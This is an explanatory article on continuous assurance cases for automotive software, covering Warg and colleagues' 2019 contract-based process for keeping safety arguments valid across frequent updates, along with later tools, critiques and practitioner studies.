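# Continuous assurance cases: Fredrik Warg and colleagues on keeping safety arguments valid through frequent software updates

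## What is an assurance case, and why do frequent updates strain it?

A continuous assurance case is a structured argument that a product has a required property, such as safety. Engineers update and reassess the argument step by step as they develop the product. Fredrik Warg, Hans Blom, Jonas Borg and Rolf Johansson proposed the idea in *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases*, a 2019 workshop paper. They argued that the traditional way of building assurance cases fits badly with frequent releases and many product variants. Their central claim is that companies can release critical products continuously if they make the assurance work part of product development.

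Warg is a senior researcher and research lead in the Dependable Transport Systems unit at RISE, a Swedish research institute. According to RISE's page *Fredrik Warg*, he holds a doctorate in computer engineering from Chalmers University of Technology (2006), has taken part in more than 15 research projects, and works on functional safety assessments and automotive safety standards. The 2019 paper came out of ESPLANADE, a project on how to show that an automated road vehicle is safe. Warg coordinated it from 2017 to 2020 with Volvo Cars, Zenuity, Veoneer and others.

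### The parts of an assurance case

A company that wants to put a self-driving function on the road has to persuade other people that it is safe enough. Test reports alone will not do that, because readers also need to know which danger each test addresses and why the tests together are sufficient. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that an outsider can check it. In its standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines an assurance case as something an auditor can examine that makes a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim, based on tangible evidence and within a stated context. As in logic, "sound" means that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the premises are all true. Updates strain an assurance case mainly because a software change can make a premise false even when the reasoning stays the same.

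*Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) describes an assurance case as a claim about the whole system, supported by sub-claims and an argument that explains why they together support it. Each sub-claim needs the same kind of support, until every branch ends in evidence or in an assumption, which the writers of the case take as given. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives test results, monitoring reports and code review reports as typical evidence. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Other assurance cases concern cybersecurity or reliability.

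The top claim is normally that a system is acceptably safe, which still allows for some risk. As Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles*, automated vehicles in open traffic will inevitably have incidents, so the developer has to make a defensible case that the remaining risk is reasonable.

Warg and Skoglund's case study concerns a positioning component, a satellite receiver that uses correction data for extra precision, in a hypothetical highway autopilot. One of its safety goals is that automated driving may start only on roads certified for it, because the function's behaviour elsewhere is undefined. The small safety case below takes that goal and its link to security from the case study; the rest is invented for illustration.

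- Claim: the highway autopilot is acceptably safe.
- Sub-claim A: the driver can switch the autopilot on only on a certified road.
- Sub-claim B: on a certified road, the autopilot keeps a safe distance from other vehicles.
- Argument: the hazard analysis found two ways for the autopilot to cause a crash, namely driving where it was never meant to drive and driving too close to others where it was. A deals with the one and B with the other.
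- Evidence for A: a test report showing that the positioning component is never wrong by more than two metres, and a review of the code that permits activation.
- Evidence for B: results of braking tests on a track and in simulation.
- Assumptions: the map of certified roads is current, and nobody is feeding the receiver false signals. The second of these needs its own cybersecurity argument, and Warg and Skoglund accordingly pair the safety goal with a security goal, protection against such spoofing.

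If the supplier then changes the positioning component's software, the claim and the test report stay the same, but the report describes a version of the component that is no longer in the car.

### The safety case in ISO 26262

Carmakers usually encounter the safety case through ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. In the ISO (2018) lifecycle, developers first describe the system and its boundaries. They then rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how likely a vehicle is to be in the situation, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Developers also derive safety goals, the top-level safety requirements, from the hazards.

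Developers then refine each safety goal into functional safety requirements, these into technical requirements for particular components, and these in turn into software and hardware requirements. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) explains that this process lets developers link every safety goal to evidence that the system meets it. ISO 26262, as quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from the safety work during development shows the system meets them.

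Practitioners have disagreed about whether ISO 26262 requires a safety argument. On a system-safety mailing list in 2014, one participant maintained that the standard prescribes only a collection of documents. Graydon (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, replied that the standard's definition of a safety case is binding, so a group that produces no argument does not conform. Graydon's reading fits the text better, but Warg and Skoglund describe a common practice closer to the other view, in which the company compiles the required documents and treats conformance to the standard as the implicit argument. This matters for a product that changes often, because an engineer with only a folder of documents can see that a test report is out of date but has no direct way to see which safety goals depended on it.

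Warg and Skoglund write that ISO 26262 requires the safety case to be complete and consistent for each product version. An incomplete case lacks evidence for some requirement on the new version, while an inconsistent one has parts that describe different versions of the product, such as requirements for version 1.2 and a test report for version 1.1. These faults may not be visible in any single document, so someone has to review the whole case.

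A manufacturer does not have to start from nothing each time. ISO provides for a change impact analysis, in which engineers work out how a modification affects functional safety, and lets them tailor the later safety activities to that change. A similar analysis applies when they reuse an existing component in a new setting. Either way, the manufacturer must still formally decide whether to release the product, and the people deciding need a case that fits that version. The 2018 edition is still current. ISO lists it for revision, and the comment period on a working draft of Part 10, the guideline volume, closed in March 2026.

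### Why the product no longer stands still

A safety case written once, before launch, suits a product that seldom changes. Safety-critical systems have tended to change little, partly because of the safety work itself. *Safety Assurance in Continuous Deployment*, a project description from Mälardalen University in Sweden, notes that the demands of re-verification and re-certification make developers and managers resist changes. A company that practises continuous deployment, by contrast, releases every finished software update to its users, often and usually in small steps. In *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2024) report that such methods are widespread in phone and web applications. A faulty release of one of these applications rarely injures anyone.

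Several developments are pushing carmakers toward frequent software updates, and security is the hardest to ignore. A connected car can be attacked from a distance, and researchers or criminals may find a weakness years after the sale. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the project's public report, treats the ability to fix such weaknesses quickly as a necessity. Carmakers usually send the update over the air, by radio, so the car doesn't have to visit a workshop. Warg and Skoglund add that the manufacturer must also show that these updates cannot compromise safety.

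Automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task when engaged, also develop quickly. Erdogan, Strandberg and colleagues (2024) see a strong business reason to deploy new versions of all complex driving functions frequently, and consider this essential for automated driving. Rolf Johansson co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 paper.

Some of the changes are planned from the start. Warg expects manufacturers to launch an ADS early with a conservative driving style and improve its performance gradually. RISE's page for a later project, *SALIENCE4CAV*, describes a similar path, with limited use cases at launch and more added later. Caution at launch makes the first safety case easier to write but later ones harder. If the first version keeps a very long distance from the car ahead, the safety argument can rely on that distance. An update that shortens it, to please passengers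 or ease traffic, weakens the support for the original claim, and the developers have to find new evidence.

Car companies also usually work with a product line, a family of product variants built from shared components. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) states that the safety case therefore has to hold however the company assembles the final system from its reusable parts, or at least for every variant in production. In Warg's account, each variant and each new version needs an updated set of safety cases.

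Automation makes these problems worse, even if updates are no more frequent. Warg and Skoglund note that engineers traditionally keep the safety-related part of a system as small and simple as they can. When they succeed, most software changes fall outside that part and don't affect the safety case. This is much harder with an automated driving system, because its function is to drive safely, which involves many of the vehicle's sensors, controls and actuators. A larger share of its updates will therefore change something the safety case depends on.

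A case can also go out of date even if the software stays the same. Sensors wear, traffic rules change, and people find new uses for a product. ISO 15026-2 therefore calls for maintaining the assurance case when the system, its environment or its use changes, and for adding to it when operation yields useful new evidence. Practice lags behind the standard. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual.

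### Twelve variants and one component

Variants multiply the work that each update creates. For example, a manufacturer might sell three car models, each with two sensor packages and in two markets with different traffic rules, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 variants. All twelve contain the same positioning component, but each has its own monolithic safety case, written as one piece for that variant.

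The supplier corrects a fault in the component. Each of the twelve cases contains evidence about the old version, so the manufacturer must reopen all twelve. In each case, engineers look for the claims that depend on positioning, decide which evidence still applies and replace the rest. They then submit the result to an assessor, the independent person or body that judges whether the case is convincing. If the component changes once a month, the manufacturer must reopen cases 12 × 12 = 144 times a year for this component alone.

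The figure is a number of cases, not hours of work, and some cases might take only an afternoon. Much of the work is also duplicated, because what must be shown about the component itself is the same in all twelve. Only its surroundings differ. One variant may have a second source of position data and another may not, so a fault that is harmless in the first could matter in the second. Even an ideal method would therefore require twelve checks, though they could be much smaller.

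### Why the manufacturer can neither skip the reassessment nor repeat it all

Even with 144 cases reopened, a manufacturer cannot safely approve small changes without review, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the change to the positioning component is a security patch that checks whether incoming correction data are genuine, and the check delays each position by a tenth of a second. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels three metres in that time, but the safety case for the highway autopilot relied on an error of at most two metres. The patch makes the car more secure but undermines sub-claim A, and a reviewer who considered only its security purpose would miss the problem.

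Rerunning the old safety tests on each new version would catch this fault if one of them measures position on a moving car, but it is not enough in general. Vöst and Wagner (2016), of BMW and the University of Stuttgart, explain in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* that the safety tests come from a safety analysis of the product, so the analysis also needs updating with every change, or the tests may no longer be the right ones. A new function can introduce a hazard that no test covers yet, and the old tests would still all pass.

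Repeating the whole assessment for every update can reduce safety by delaying fixes. Suppose a full reassessment takes three weeks per variant and the company can run two at a time. The twelve variants then take 18 weeks, so the last customers drive for four months with a flaw that the manufacturer already knows how to fix. The company could finish fewer than three such rounds a year, while monthly updates would require twelve. It would probably start releasing changes in large batches, which are harder to analyse than small ones. The three-week figure is invented, but the work is expensive. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin and Bouchekir (2024) say that even fitting a ready-made argument pattern to a particular system is costly and time-consuming, and that maintenance is especially complex when requirements change or a claim no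 longer holds.

The remaining option is to reassess only the parts of the case that a change affects. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends this but leaves open how often a company should produce a new case and whether that should depend on the size of the change. Before either question, engineers face the harder problem of working out which parts they can leave alone. They need a reason to believe that the change does not affect those parts, and a monolithic case has no internal boundaries at which they can stop checking. Warg and colleagues address this by dividing the case along the same lines as the product, with a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

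## How does the 2019 process keep the case valid from one release to the next?

In outline, when a component changes, engineers redo that component's part of the case and check its contract in every product that contains it. They reopen other parts only where the check fails. In the ESPLANADE report, Warg lists five practices that make this possible:

- building the product from components with contracts;
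- giving each component its own part of the assurance case;
- refining the product and the case in steps, with data from vehicles in use and a plan for how the argument will grow;
- reusing patterns for arguments and contracts;
- assessing the case continuously during development, in combination with confirmation reviews and audits.

### What a component contract contains

For example, the contract for the positioning component in Warg and Skoglund's case study might assume that the receiver has at least six satellites in view and guarantee that the reported position is accurate to within half a metre. If only five satellites are in view, the guarantee no longer applies.

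A safety contract covers the properties whose loss could breach a safety requirement. Warg sees its core as a description of how the component can fail and what measures guard against failure. For example, a measure might ensure that a one-bit error in the component's input never causes a failure at its output. For sensors, the project proposed separate assumptions and guarantees for conditions in which a sensor is known to perform poorly. Each guarantee would hold only up to a stated integrity level.

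Warg expects tools to at least partly automate the matching of safety contracts with each other. But the project did not find a way of writing contracts that was both efficient and easy to use, and left this to future research. Until someone finds one, engineers will have to compare many contracts by reading them.

### When a new version can replace the old one

Suppose the product relies on a contract with assumptions A and guarantee G, and the new version of the component comes with assumptions A′ and guarantee G′. The new version can take the old one's place if:

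1. A implies A′, and
2. A and G′ together imply G.

This is the general rule of contract theory, not a quotation from the 2019 paper. It works because the product already satisfies A, which the old component needed. By condition 1, the product also satisfies A′, so the new component delivers G′. By condition 2, G then still holds, and so does every argument that relied on it. Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021), in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, prove the rule in this form for a standard class of models in control engineering.

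*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes the better contract more simply, as the one with weaker assumptions and stronger promises. Taken literally, this wording rules out some sound replacements. Suppose a new positioning component needs only four satellites, and guarantees an error of at most 0.4 metres with six or more in view and at most 3 metres with four or five. It is a sound replacement in a product that always has six satellites in view, because the 3-metre case never arises there. Under the literal wording, though, the 3-metre guarantee counts as a weaker promise. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) writes every guarantee in the form "if the assumptions hold, then ...", which makes the simpler wording exact.

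Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) demonstrate a gap in the rule with a small example in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. A component receives a number x and must output 2x, in a system where x is always at least 2. A supplier offers a version that accepts a wider range of inputs and guarantees that the output is 2x and that x is below 1. This contract has weaker assumptions and a stronger guarantee, so it satisfies the rule. Yet the component cannot work in the system, because x is never below 1 there. The problem is that the guarantee restricts the component's input, which the component doesn't control. Yu and colleagues add a condition that excludes such contracts. In practice, a reviewer should reject a positioning contract that "guarantees" ten visible satellites, since that belongs among the assumptions.

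### Fragments and the "leaning V"

The second practice gives each component an assurance case fragment, the part of the case that belongs to the component and can be reused with it. In Warg's account, a fragment holds everything from an ISO 26262 safety case that is relevant to the component, including the safety plan, the documents and results the standard requires, and an assessment of the component. The developers often don't know which vehicle will use the component, so they build it as an element out of context, for an assumed use. Whoever installs it must compare that assumed use with the real one.

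To compose fragments into a complete case, engineers check whether another component's guarantee or a known property of the vehicle or the road covers each assumption. They also have to show that the guarantees together are enough to meet the product's safety goals.

That last step is difficult because safety goals and component guarantees use different vocabularies. For example, the safety goal "Automated driving may start only on certified roads" is about roads, while the component guarantee "the position error is at most two metres" is about a receiver. Warg calls this difference a semantic gap. In the ordinary V-model, engineers work down from product requirements to detailed design on the left side of the V, then back up through testing on the right. The "leaning V" puts abstraction and aggregation, which the V-model merges, on separate axes. The vertical axis runs from general intentions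 down to detailed design, and the horizontal axis runs from single units to the whole function. Each box in the diagram is a model of the function at one level of abstraction and one level of aggregation, and the arrows between boxes are contracts.

For the positioning component, a first step might turn the safety goal into a requirement to identify the current road correctly. A second might turn that into a limit on position error, based on the distance between roads on the map. Each step needs its own argument that the lower-level requirements satisfy the higher one, and the project aimed to make each argument simple enough for a domain expert to review. Warg is explicit that contracts alone do not close the semantic gap, because they mark the steps but people still have to argue each one.

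### Argument patterns and the contract module

Writing all these arguments from scratch for every component would cancel much of the saving, so engineers reuse patterns. Warg and Skoglund provide a set in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation for assurance arguments. A pattern is an argument with blanks. For example, "{Goal} is acceptably safe" becomes a claim about a particular lane-keeping assistant once an engineer fills in the name.

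Warg and colleagues divide the argument into modules. The top module contains the claim that the system has all its required qualities, such as safety and cybersecurity. The modules below it follow the development lifecycle, from the overall concept through logical elements and components to software and hardware, with separate modules for management, production and maintenance. The argument for each requirement follows the same small pattern, with the claim that engineers have refined the requirement correctly to the next level and verified the result. A reviewer who understands this pattern can use it at every level.

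Where the product relies on a ready-made component, Warg and Skoglund insert a contract module. It contains a "glue argument" for why a claim proved for the component's assumed use also supports the claim that the real product needs. When the component changes, engineers revise the glue argument and can often leave the product's own argument unchanged.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, warn against confusing a GSN contract, which is a piece of argument, with a component contract, which is a specification. They also show why the intermediate module is useful. If the system's argument refers directly to a component's guarantee, engineers who replace the component must scrutinise the system's entire argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud instead include only the system's assumptions in its module, and put the argument that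 the component meets them in a separate module. Replacing the component then changes that separate module and the component's own, but not the system's.

Other modules deal with interplay, the ways in which one quality affects another. Warg and Skoglund repeat the link between the certified-roads goal and its protection against spoofing at each lower level of the design, so an engineer who changes the protection can follow the link to the safety goal it supports. The number of links grows quickly, though, because three qualities form three pairs and five form ten, not counting larger combinations. Warg and Skoglund accept that the arguments can become very large and that the approach needs good tools. Software can find a claim without support or an evidence entry that refers to nothing, but people must still judge whether the evidence is convincing.

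### An illustrative example: two updates to the positioning component

The scenario and figures are invented. Suppose a later highway autopilot also uses the positioning component to tell which lane the car is in. This takes more precision than recognising a certified road, so the driving function needs positions accurate to within 0.5 metres. The current component guarantees accuracy to within 0.3 metres, provided correction data arrive once a second.

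In the first update, the new version guarantees an error of at most 0.4 metres under the same assumption. It fails the replacement rule if G is the old guarantee of 0.3 metres, but nothing in the product relied on that limit. If the engineers instead take G to be what the driving function needs, the new version passes with 0.1 metres to spare. The supplier redoes one fragment, with new tests, a code review and a new assessment of the component. The manufacturer then checks the contract in each of the twelve variants described earlier and leaves the driving function's fragment unchanged.

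If the new version had needed correction data twice a second, but the data service in one of the two markets had supplied it only once a second, six of the twelve checks would have failed, one for each variant sold in that market. The manufacturer could then have updated only the other six variants.

In the second update, the new version guarantees only that the positioning error is at most 0.7 metres. This exceeds the 0.5-metre limit, so the change spreads up to the driving function. Its engineers might add a camera that reads lane markings, so that the function can tolerate a positioning error of one metre. They would have to revise the driving function's fragment and supply evidence about the camera. If the function's guarantee to the rest of the vehicle still holds, the change spreads no further.

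If they can't restore that guarantee, the change affects the safety goals, and the manufacturer must restrict the function or reject the update. But if the update closes a security hole, rejecting it leaves the hole open. The contract check shows this conflict before release, but the manufacturer still has to decide which risk to accept or find another design.

### What if the contract leaves something out?

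Both updates rely on the contract naming every property that matters. The security patch described earlier added a delay, so each position lagged by three metres at motorway speed. If the contract limits only the error at the moment of measurement, the patched component can still meet the 0.4-metre guarantee and pass all twelve checks.

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, argue that such omissions are unavoidable. Whether a component's behaviour is dangerous depends on the system around it. Their example is software that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. The danger of a wrong estimate is easy to miss, but the driver may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine loses power. Developers of a reusable component can't foresee every such chain of events, so Graydon and Bate call its safety contracts "guesses" about what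 a future system might require. Developers also can't reliably list everything their own software depends on.

The Ariane 5 crash is the standard example of the danger of reusing software. Šljivo (2015) explains in *Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts* that the rocket crashed because of a software component reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked safely.

Graydon and Bate identify properties that a contract can miss besides the component's intended function: memory use, timing, dependence on a particular processor or operating system, and how failures arise and spread. A contract about timing may have to be very narrow to be accurate. In one of their examples, a task takes at most one millisecond, but only with a named compiler and settings, on one processor model at about 200 megahertz, with its caches off and no interruptions. They still mark the figure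 as informative only, because small differences in the next system could invalidate it.

They also insist that developers rerun functional tests whenever they recompile a component for a different processor, even if its source code is unchanged. This qualifies the claim that the first update affects only one fragment, because if the twelve variants use two processor types, the supplier needs two sets of test results. Graydon and Bate propose splitting the component's argument into two parts. One part holds evidence that doesn't depend on the system, such as a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements. The other is a pattern with marked gaps for results that each system's developers must supply.

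More seriously for the 2019 process, they conclude that engineers cannot assume a product is safe just because it meets all the stated assumptions, and that a safety analysis of the component in its actual system is still essential. Their argument concerns reuse in new systems, and they leave the role of contracts in maintenance for later work. But the argument also applies to updates, because an update can introduce behaviour that the old contract did not cover. Contracts can therefore save engineers from regenerating a lot of evidence, but someone must still examine each update in the context of the whole vehicle.

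### Operational data and continuous assessment

Data from vehicles in use can reveal gaps in a contract that earlier analysis missed. If cars often receive signals from fewer than six satellites near tall buildings, the assumption is wrong there, regardless of the original test results. Because these data arrive after release, they can correct a case but cannot replace the analysis done beforehand.

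Warg also wants companies to use operational data for planned changes. When a company plans a product change, it writes a forward-looking assurance case, which sets out how the argument will have to change with the product. Suppose the manufacturer plans to shorten the cautious following distance that its autopilot keeps at launch. The later case will need evidence about how hard other drivers brake on the roads in question. If the manufacturer identifies this need early, the first version can record braking data from launch. Otherwise, it may have to release an update just to start collecting the data. Cassel, Beckman and colleagues (2024), in *DevOps Safety*, likewise call for a product plan that includes collecting operational data for future safety cases.

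The remaining practice is continuous assessment. An assessor who sees the case only when development is finished can hold up every release, however small the change. Warg's process integrates assessment with development, and each fragment includes an assessment of its component, so much of the judging can happen before the final product is assembled. In addition, confirmation reviews check important safety documents against the standard, and audits check whether the company follows its own safety process. Continuous assessment can weaken the assessor's independence, because someone who comments on the argument every week may end up helping to write it, and will find it harder to reject. Warg's summary includes no specific way to prevent this, though the separate reviews and audits provide some protection.

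### What the process inherited, and what it added

Most parts of the process are older than the process itself. Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract for object-oriented programming. Šljivo explains that the calling code must meet a contract's conditions on entry to a routine, and the routine must meet the conditions on exit. Safety researchers later extended such contracts to failures and their effects, and by 2007 others were writing about modular certification. Using contracts for product lines was not new either. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina build safety cases for product lines from contracts, and describe arguing about every possible configuration as an open research problem.

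Developers in the Japanese DEOS project had already revised assurance cases in step with software updates. In *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, Kuramitsu (2016) reports on one trial with Aspen, an online service for programming exercises. Aspen's assurance case went through 40 revisions and grew from 4 elements to 134. There was no regulator, so the developer, operator, owner and a teacher who used the service checked each other's claims, and the case recorded who had made each one. Before the service opened, the operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims.

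Aspen shows that a small group can keep a case up to date, but it is weak evidence that this would work for cars. The service was not safety-critical, and it still had failures during the trial. The teacher and the owner also accepted questionable evidence from the operator because they knew too little to challenge it, which is a good reason to use a qualified assessor.

Warg, Borg and colleagues combined these ideas into a single process for product lines of critical systems. DEOS was a precedent for revising the whole case often, while contracts and modules offered a way to limit how much of the case each revision affects. In the 2019 process, they also added continuous assessment so that an assessor's judgement would be ready at the same time as the software.

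## Has the process been tested, and who has taken it further?

No one seems to have published a trial of the whole process on a real product. Other researchers have taken up parts of it, built tools for some of the steps, and asked practitioners what hinders frequent safety-critical updates.

### The authors' own evidence

The ESPLANADE researchers planned to evaluate their methods on example driving functions and with prototype tools. They produced 18 papers and 13 reports, but Warg writes that they spent less effort than planned on prototype tools because the main advances came late in the project. In the project report's table of planned uses, Warg marked product development but left "Introduced on the market" blank. These remarks cover the whole project, not just the work on continuous deployment. Tools for checking contracts faced the further obstacle that, without a settled notation,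 they had no standard format to read.

Warg then led SALIENCE4CAV, which ran from 2021 to 2023. RISE planned to include work on continuous safety cases. In its final summary for Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, RISE reports 15 publications and describes the method development as mainly theoretical, with simulations in some cases. The researchers validated their results through peer review, presentations and feedback from industrial partners. Such feedback can reveal a weak argument or an impractical method, but not how long an update takes or how often a contract check misses a hazard.

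The summary has one sentence on safety contracts for agile development, after results on subjects such as cautious driving and safe emergency manoeuvres. The project also included work on machine learning and helped fund a 2025 review by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren.

In their literature review *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) cite SALIENCE4CAV's 2024 public report for the view that a continuous, machine-readable safety case first needs a framework connecting operational data, design documents and test results. They also cite it for the gradual removal of conservative limits, as in ESPLANADE, but caution that the report's proposals may still need validation.

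### Zeller's criticism and pipeline

In an early outside assessment, Zeller of Siemens calls the methods and tools in earlier proposals "very abstract and immature" (*Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, 2021). DevOps means running development and operation as one loop, with frequent releases and feedback from use. The criticism covers the 2019 paper and Vöst and Wagner's *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*. Zeller describes a pipeline with repeated safety analysis and automatically generated tests, which fits Vöst and Wagner's work better. But the point about tools also applies to the 2019 process, since Warg's own report left the contract notation unfinished.

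Zeller's alternative would automate most of the work between a design change and a finished safety case:

1. Engineers describe the system in models that software can read, and assign each safety requirement to a part of the system.
2. Software derives a component fault tree for each part. The tree shows how faults inside the part, or arriving at its inputs, cause failures at its outputs.
3. Software joins these trees into one for the whole system, following the connections in the design.
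4. From the joined tree, software generates tests that inject faults and check whether the safety mechanisms respond.
5. Software links the results to the claims they support in a machine-readable safety case.

Suppose, for example, that the positioning component gives a wrong position if its receiver fails, or if correction data arrive late and the component's own timeout check also fails. In a variant with a lane camera, the car loses track of its lane only if the position is wrong and the camera also fails. Without the camera, a wrong position is enough. Engineers can reuse the same component tree in all twelve variants and use software to trace the effects of a failure in each. A failed contract check shows that a promise no longer holds, but engineers need the joined tree to see what could follow.

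The links in the safety case help with change impact analysis. When the positioning component changes, software can follow them to the component's fault tree, its tests and the claims that rely on the results. It can then regenerate the tree and rerun the tests. But the links cover only the dependencies that someone has recorded. The security patch that delayed each position would raise an alarm only if the model treated a late position as a failure.

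Zeller therefore lists fully automated impact analysis among the problems still to solve. Software would have to find every step of the safety work that a change affects, including the hazard analysis, and make the necessary updates. In the proposed pipeline, engineers do the hazard analysis by hand before the first step. They also write the basic structure of the argument and revise it when requirements change, and independent assessors still review the result. If nobody reviews a tool's output, the company must qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for the purpose. Zeller's pipeline is more concrete than the 2019 process, but it is also a sketch that has not been tested as a whole.

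### Tools that keep a case up to date

In 2024, two groups demonstrated tools for maintaining an assurance case. Sorokin, Bouchekir and three colleagues applied the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that connects separate engineering tools, to an industrial automated valet parking system. They translated an existing argument pattern into workflows, which are formal instructions that the framework can execute. They found that the framework could create and maintain the evidence needed for the case, though they describe this as preliminary experience. The work shows that software can take over some of the upkeep of a case for a realistic automotive system, but engineers still have to write the pattern.

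In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (September 2024), Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues presented CLARISSA, a method and set of tools developed for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Engineers build a case from "theories", reusable pieces of argument that experts can assess in advance. Each theory lists the conditions for using it, the evidence it needs and its "defeaters", known reasons why the argument might fail. Whenever engineers use a theory, they must meet the conditions, supply the evidence, and either refute each defeater or justify accepting the remaining risk.

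For example, a theory about positioning might include the defeater "processing delays the reported position". The engineers releasing the security patch would then have had to address the delay, even if the component contract left it out. Defeaters can make up for some gaps in contracts, but only where someone has foreseen the danger.

CLARISSA also calculates how weaker evidence affects the claims above it. Under its preferred rule, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims and about the reasoning that connects them. Suppose engineers assign 1% doubt to sub-claim A of the highway autopilot's case, 2% to sub-claim B, and 1% to the argument that A and B are enough. The doubt about the top claim is then 4%. If an update makes the test report for A obsolete and raises the doubt about A to 20%, the total becomes 23%. The rule is cautious because the probability that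 at least one of several statements is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

One of CLARISSA's measures of evidence divides the probability of a result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an accurate positioning component passes a test 99% of the time. If an inaccurate one passes 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.1, so a pass is weak evidence that the component is accurate. If an inaccurate one passes 1% of the time, the ratio is 99. The measure is useful after an update, because a test written before a function existed may pass whether or not the new function is safe.

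Varadarajan and colleagues connected the tools to an automated software release pipeline and illustrated them with a scenario involving design changes. The probabilities are still people's judgements, so an assessor would have to ask where each one came from.

### Where updates lose time

In a study first published in 2022, Nouri and colleagues interviewed eight automotive practitioners to find out what slows companies down. The interviewees came from the researchers' industrial network and included a solution architect, a verification engineer and a function developer, but nobody with the job title of assessor. Each interview was planned to last about an hour. The researchers confirmed their notes with the interviewees and used them, along with standards and earlier literature, to identify nine challenges. Because the sample was small and chosen for convenience, the study cannot show how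 common these challenges are.

One obstacle is change impact analysis, which takes so much time that companies may analyse several changes as a batch. This delays both the release of each change to customers and the data developers need for the next one. Small releases would avoid these delays only if each analysis took much less time, which is the aim of the 2019 process.

Hazard analysis is another obstacle, and contracts help less with it. Nouri and colleagues report that it takes several weeks to months, and that even a slight change to a function's speed range would require a revised or new analysis. If the positioning component still meets its contract after a correction, the hazard analysis can stay the same. But if the manufacturer raises the autopilot's top speed, engineers have to reconsider the hazards because the vehicle is doing something new. The old sensors may also have too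 short a range for the higher speed, which a software update can't fix.

*DevOps Safety*, the 2024 position paper that Johansson co-wrote, gives a bleaker estimate. Cassel and colleagues expect that simply combining today's DevOps methods with traditional safety and security work would result in lead times of many months at best and years at worst. Engineers still do much of the analysis by hand, including working out what a change affects, and the analysis has to cover the whole vehicle in its surroundings, not just the software.

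Cassel and colleagues offer no measurements for this estimate. Nouri and colleagues cite a lower figure from Munk and Schweizer, who estimate that updating the safety case for a bug fix takes up to two weeks. Both estimates can be right, since a bug fix is a small change and updating the case is only one part of a release. Even two weeks would take up about half of a monthly release cycle. By comparison, the self-driving company AutoX has said that efficient testing, including simulation, let it update its software within two days.

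Cassel and colleagues propose keeping much of the 2019 approach, including modular components and planned collection of operational data. They would add a single information model that describes functions, requirements and solutions in a formal language, from the whole driving system down to hardware and software. Software could then calculate the impact of a change, and engineers would retest only the affected components. So five years after the 2019 paper, one of its authors was still presenting this as research to be done.

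### What the literature review took from the 2019 paper

Nouri and colleagues' 2025 review does include the 2019 paper. They searched four literature databases, followed up references and added safety reports that companies had published. They write of 319 extracted studies, which probably counts search results, since the reference list has only about 110 entries. They sorted the difficulties into 11 groups:

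- separation of safety work from software work
- changing requirements
- safety analysis
- software architecture
- verification and validation
- monitoring in operation
- the safety argument
- certification and assessment
- change impact analysis
- tools
- conflicts between safety and security

The review cites the 2019 paper for five of the solutions it lists, including modular safety cases, contracts and forward-looking safety cases. The only solution it lists for certification and assessment is to combine assessment with development, and it cites only the 2019 paper for this. Other papers, including Zeller's, also recommend involving assessors early, but the review found no study showing how well this works. Nouri and colleagues say that researchers still need to assess how effective the solutions are in general.

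They also report that no publication questioned the validity of any proposed solution. This is weak evidence for the solutions, because researchers can repeat a reasonable idea for years without testing it. Two statements in the review are also in tension. The first, which cites the 2019 paper, is that a change inside a component does not affect the product's safety if it leaves the safety contract unaffected. The second is that engineers must analyse the entire system for the effects of each feature release, even when only software has changed. Graydon and Bate's warning about incomplete contracts favours the second statement.

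### Who has to approve an update?

Continuous assessment has to satisfy people outside the development team. Under ISO 26262, a sufficiently independent assessor reviews the safety work before release. Before a vehicle can go on the market, a public authority must also grant type approval, which confirms that the type of vehicle meets legal requirements. Practitioners told Nouri and colleagues that national rules may forbid certain modifications to a type-approved vehicle.

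UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, calls for auditors and assessors who are competent in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but have limitations, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

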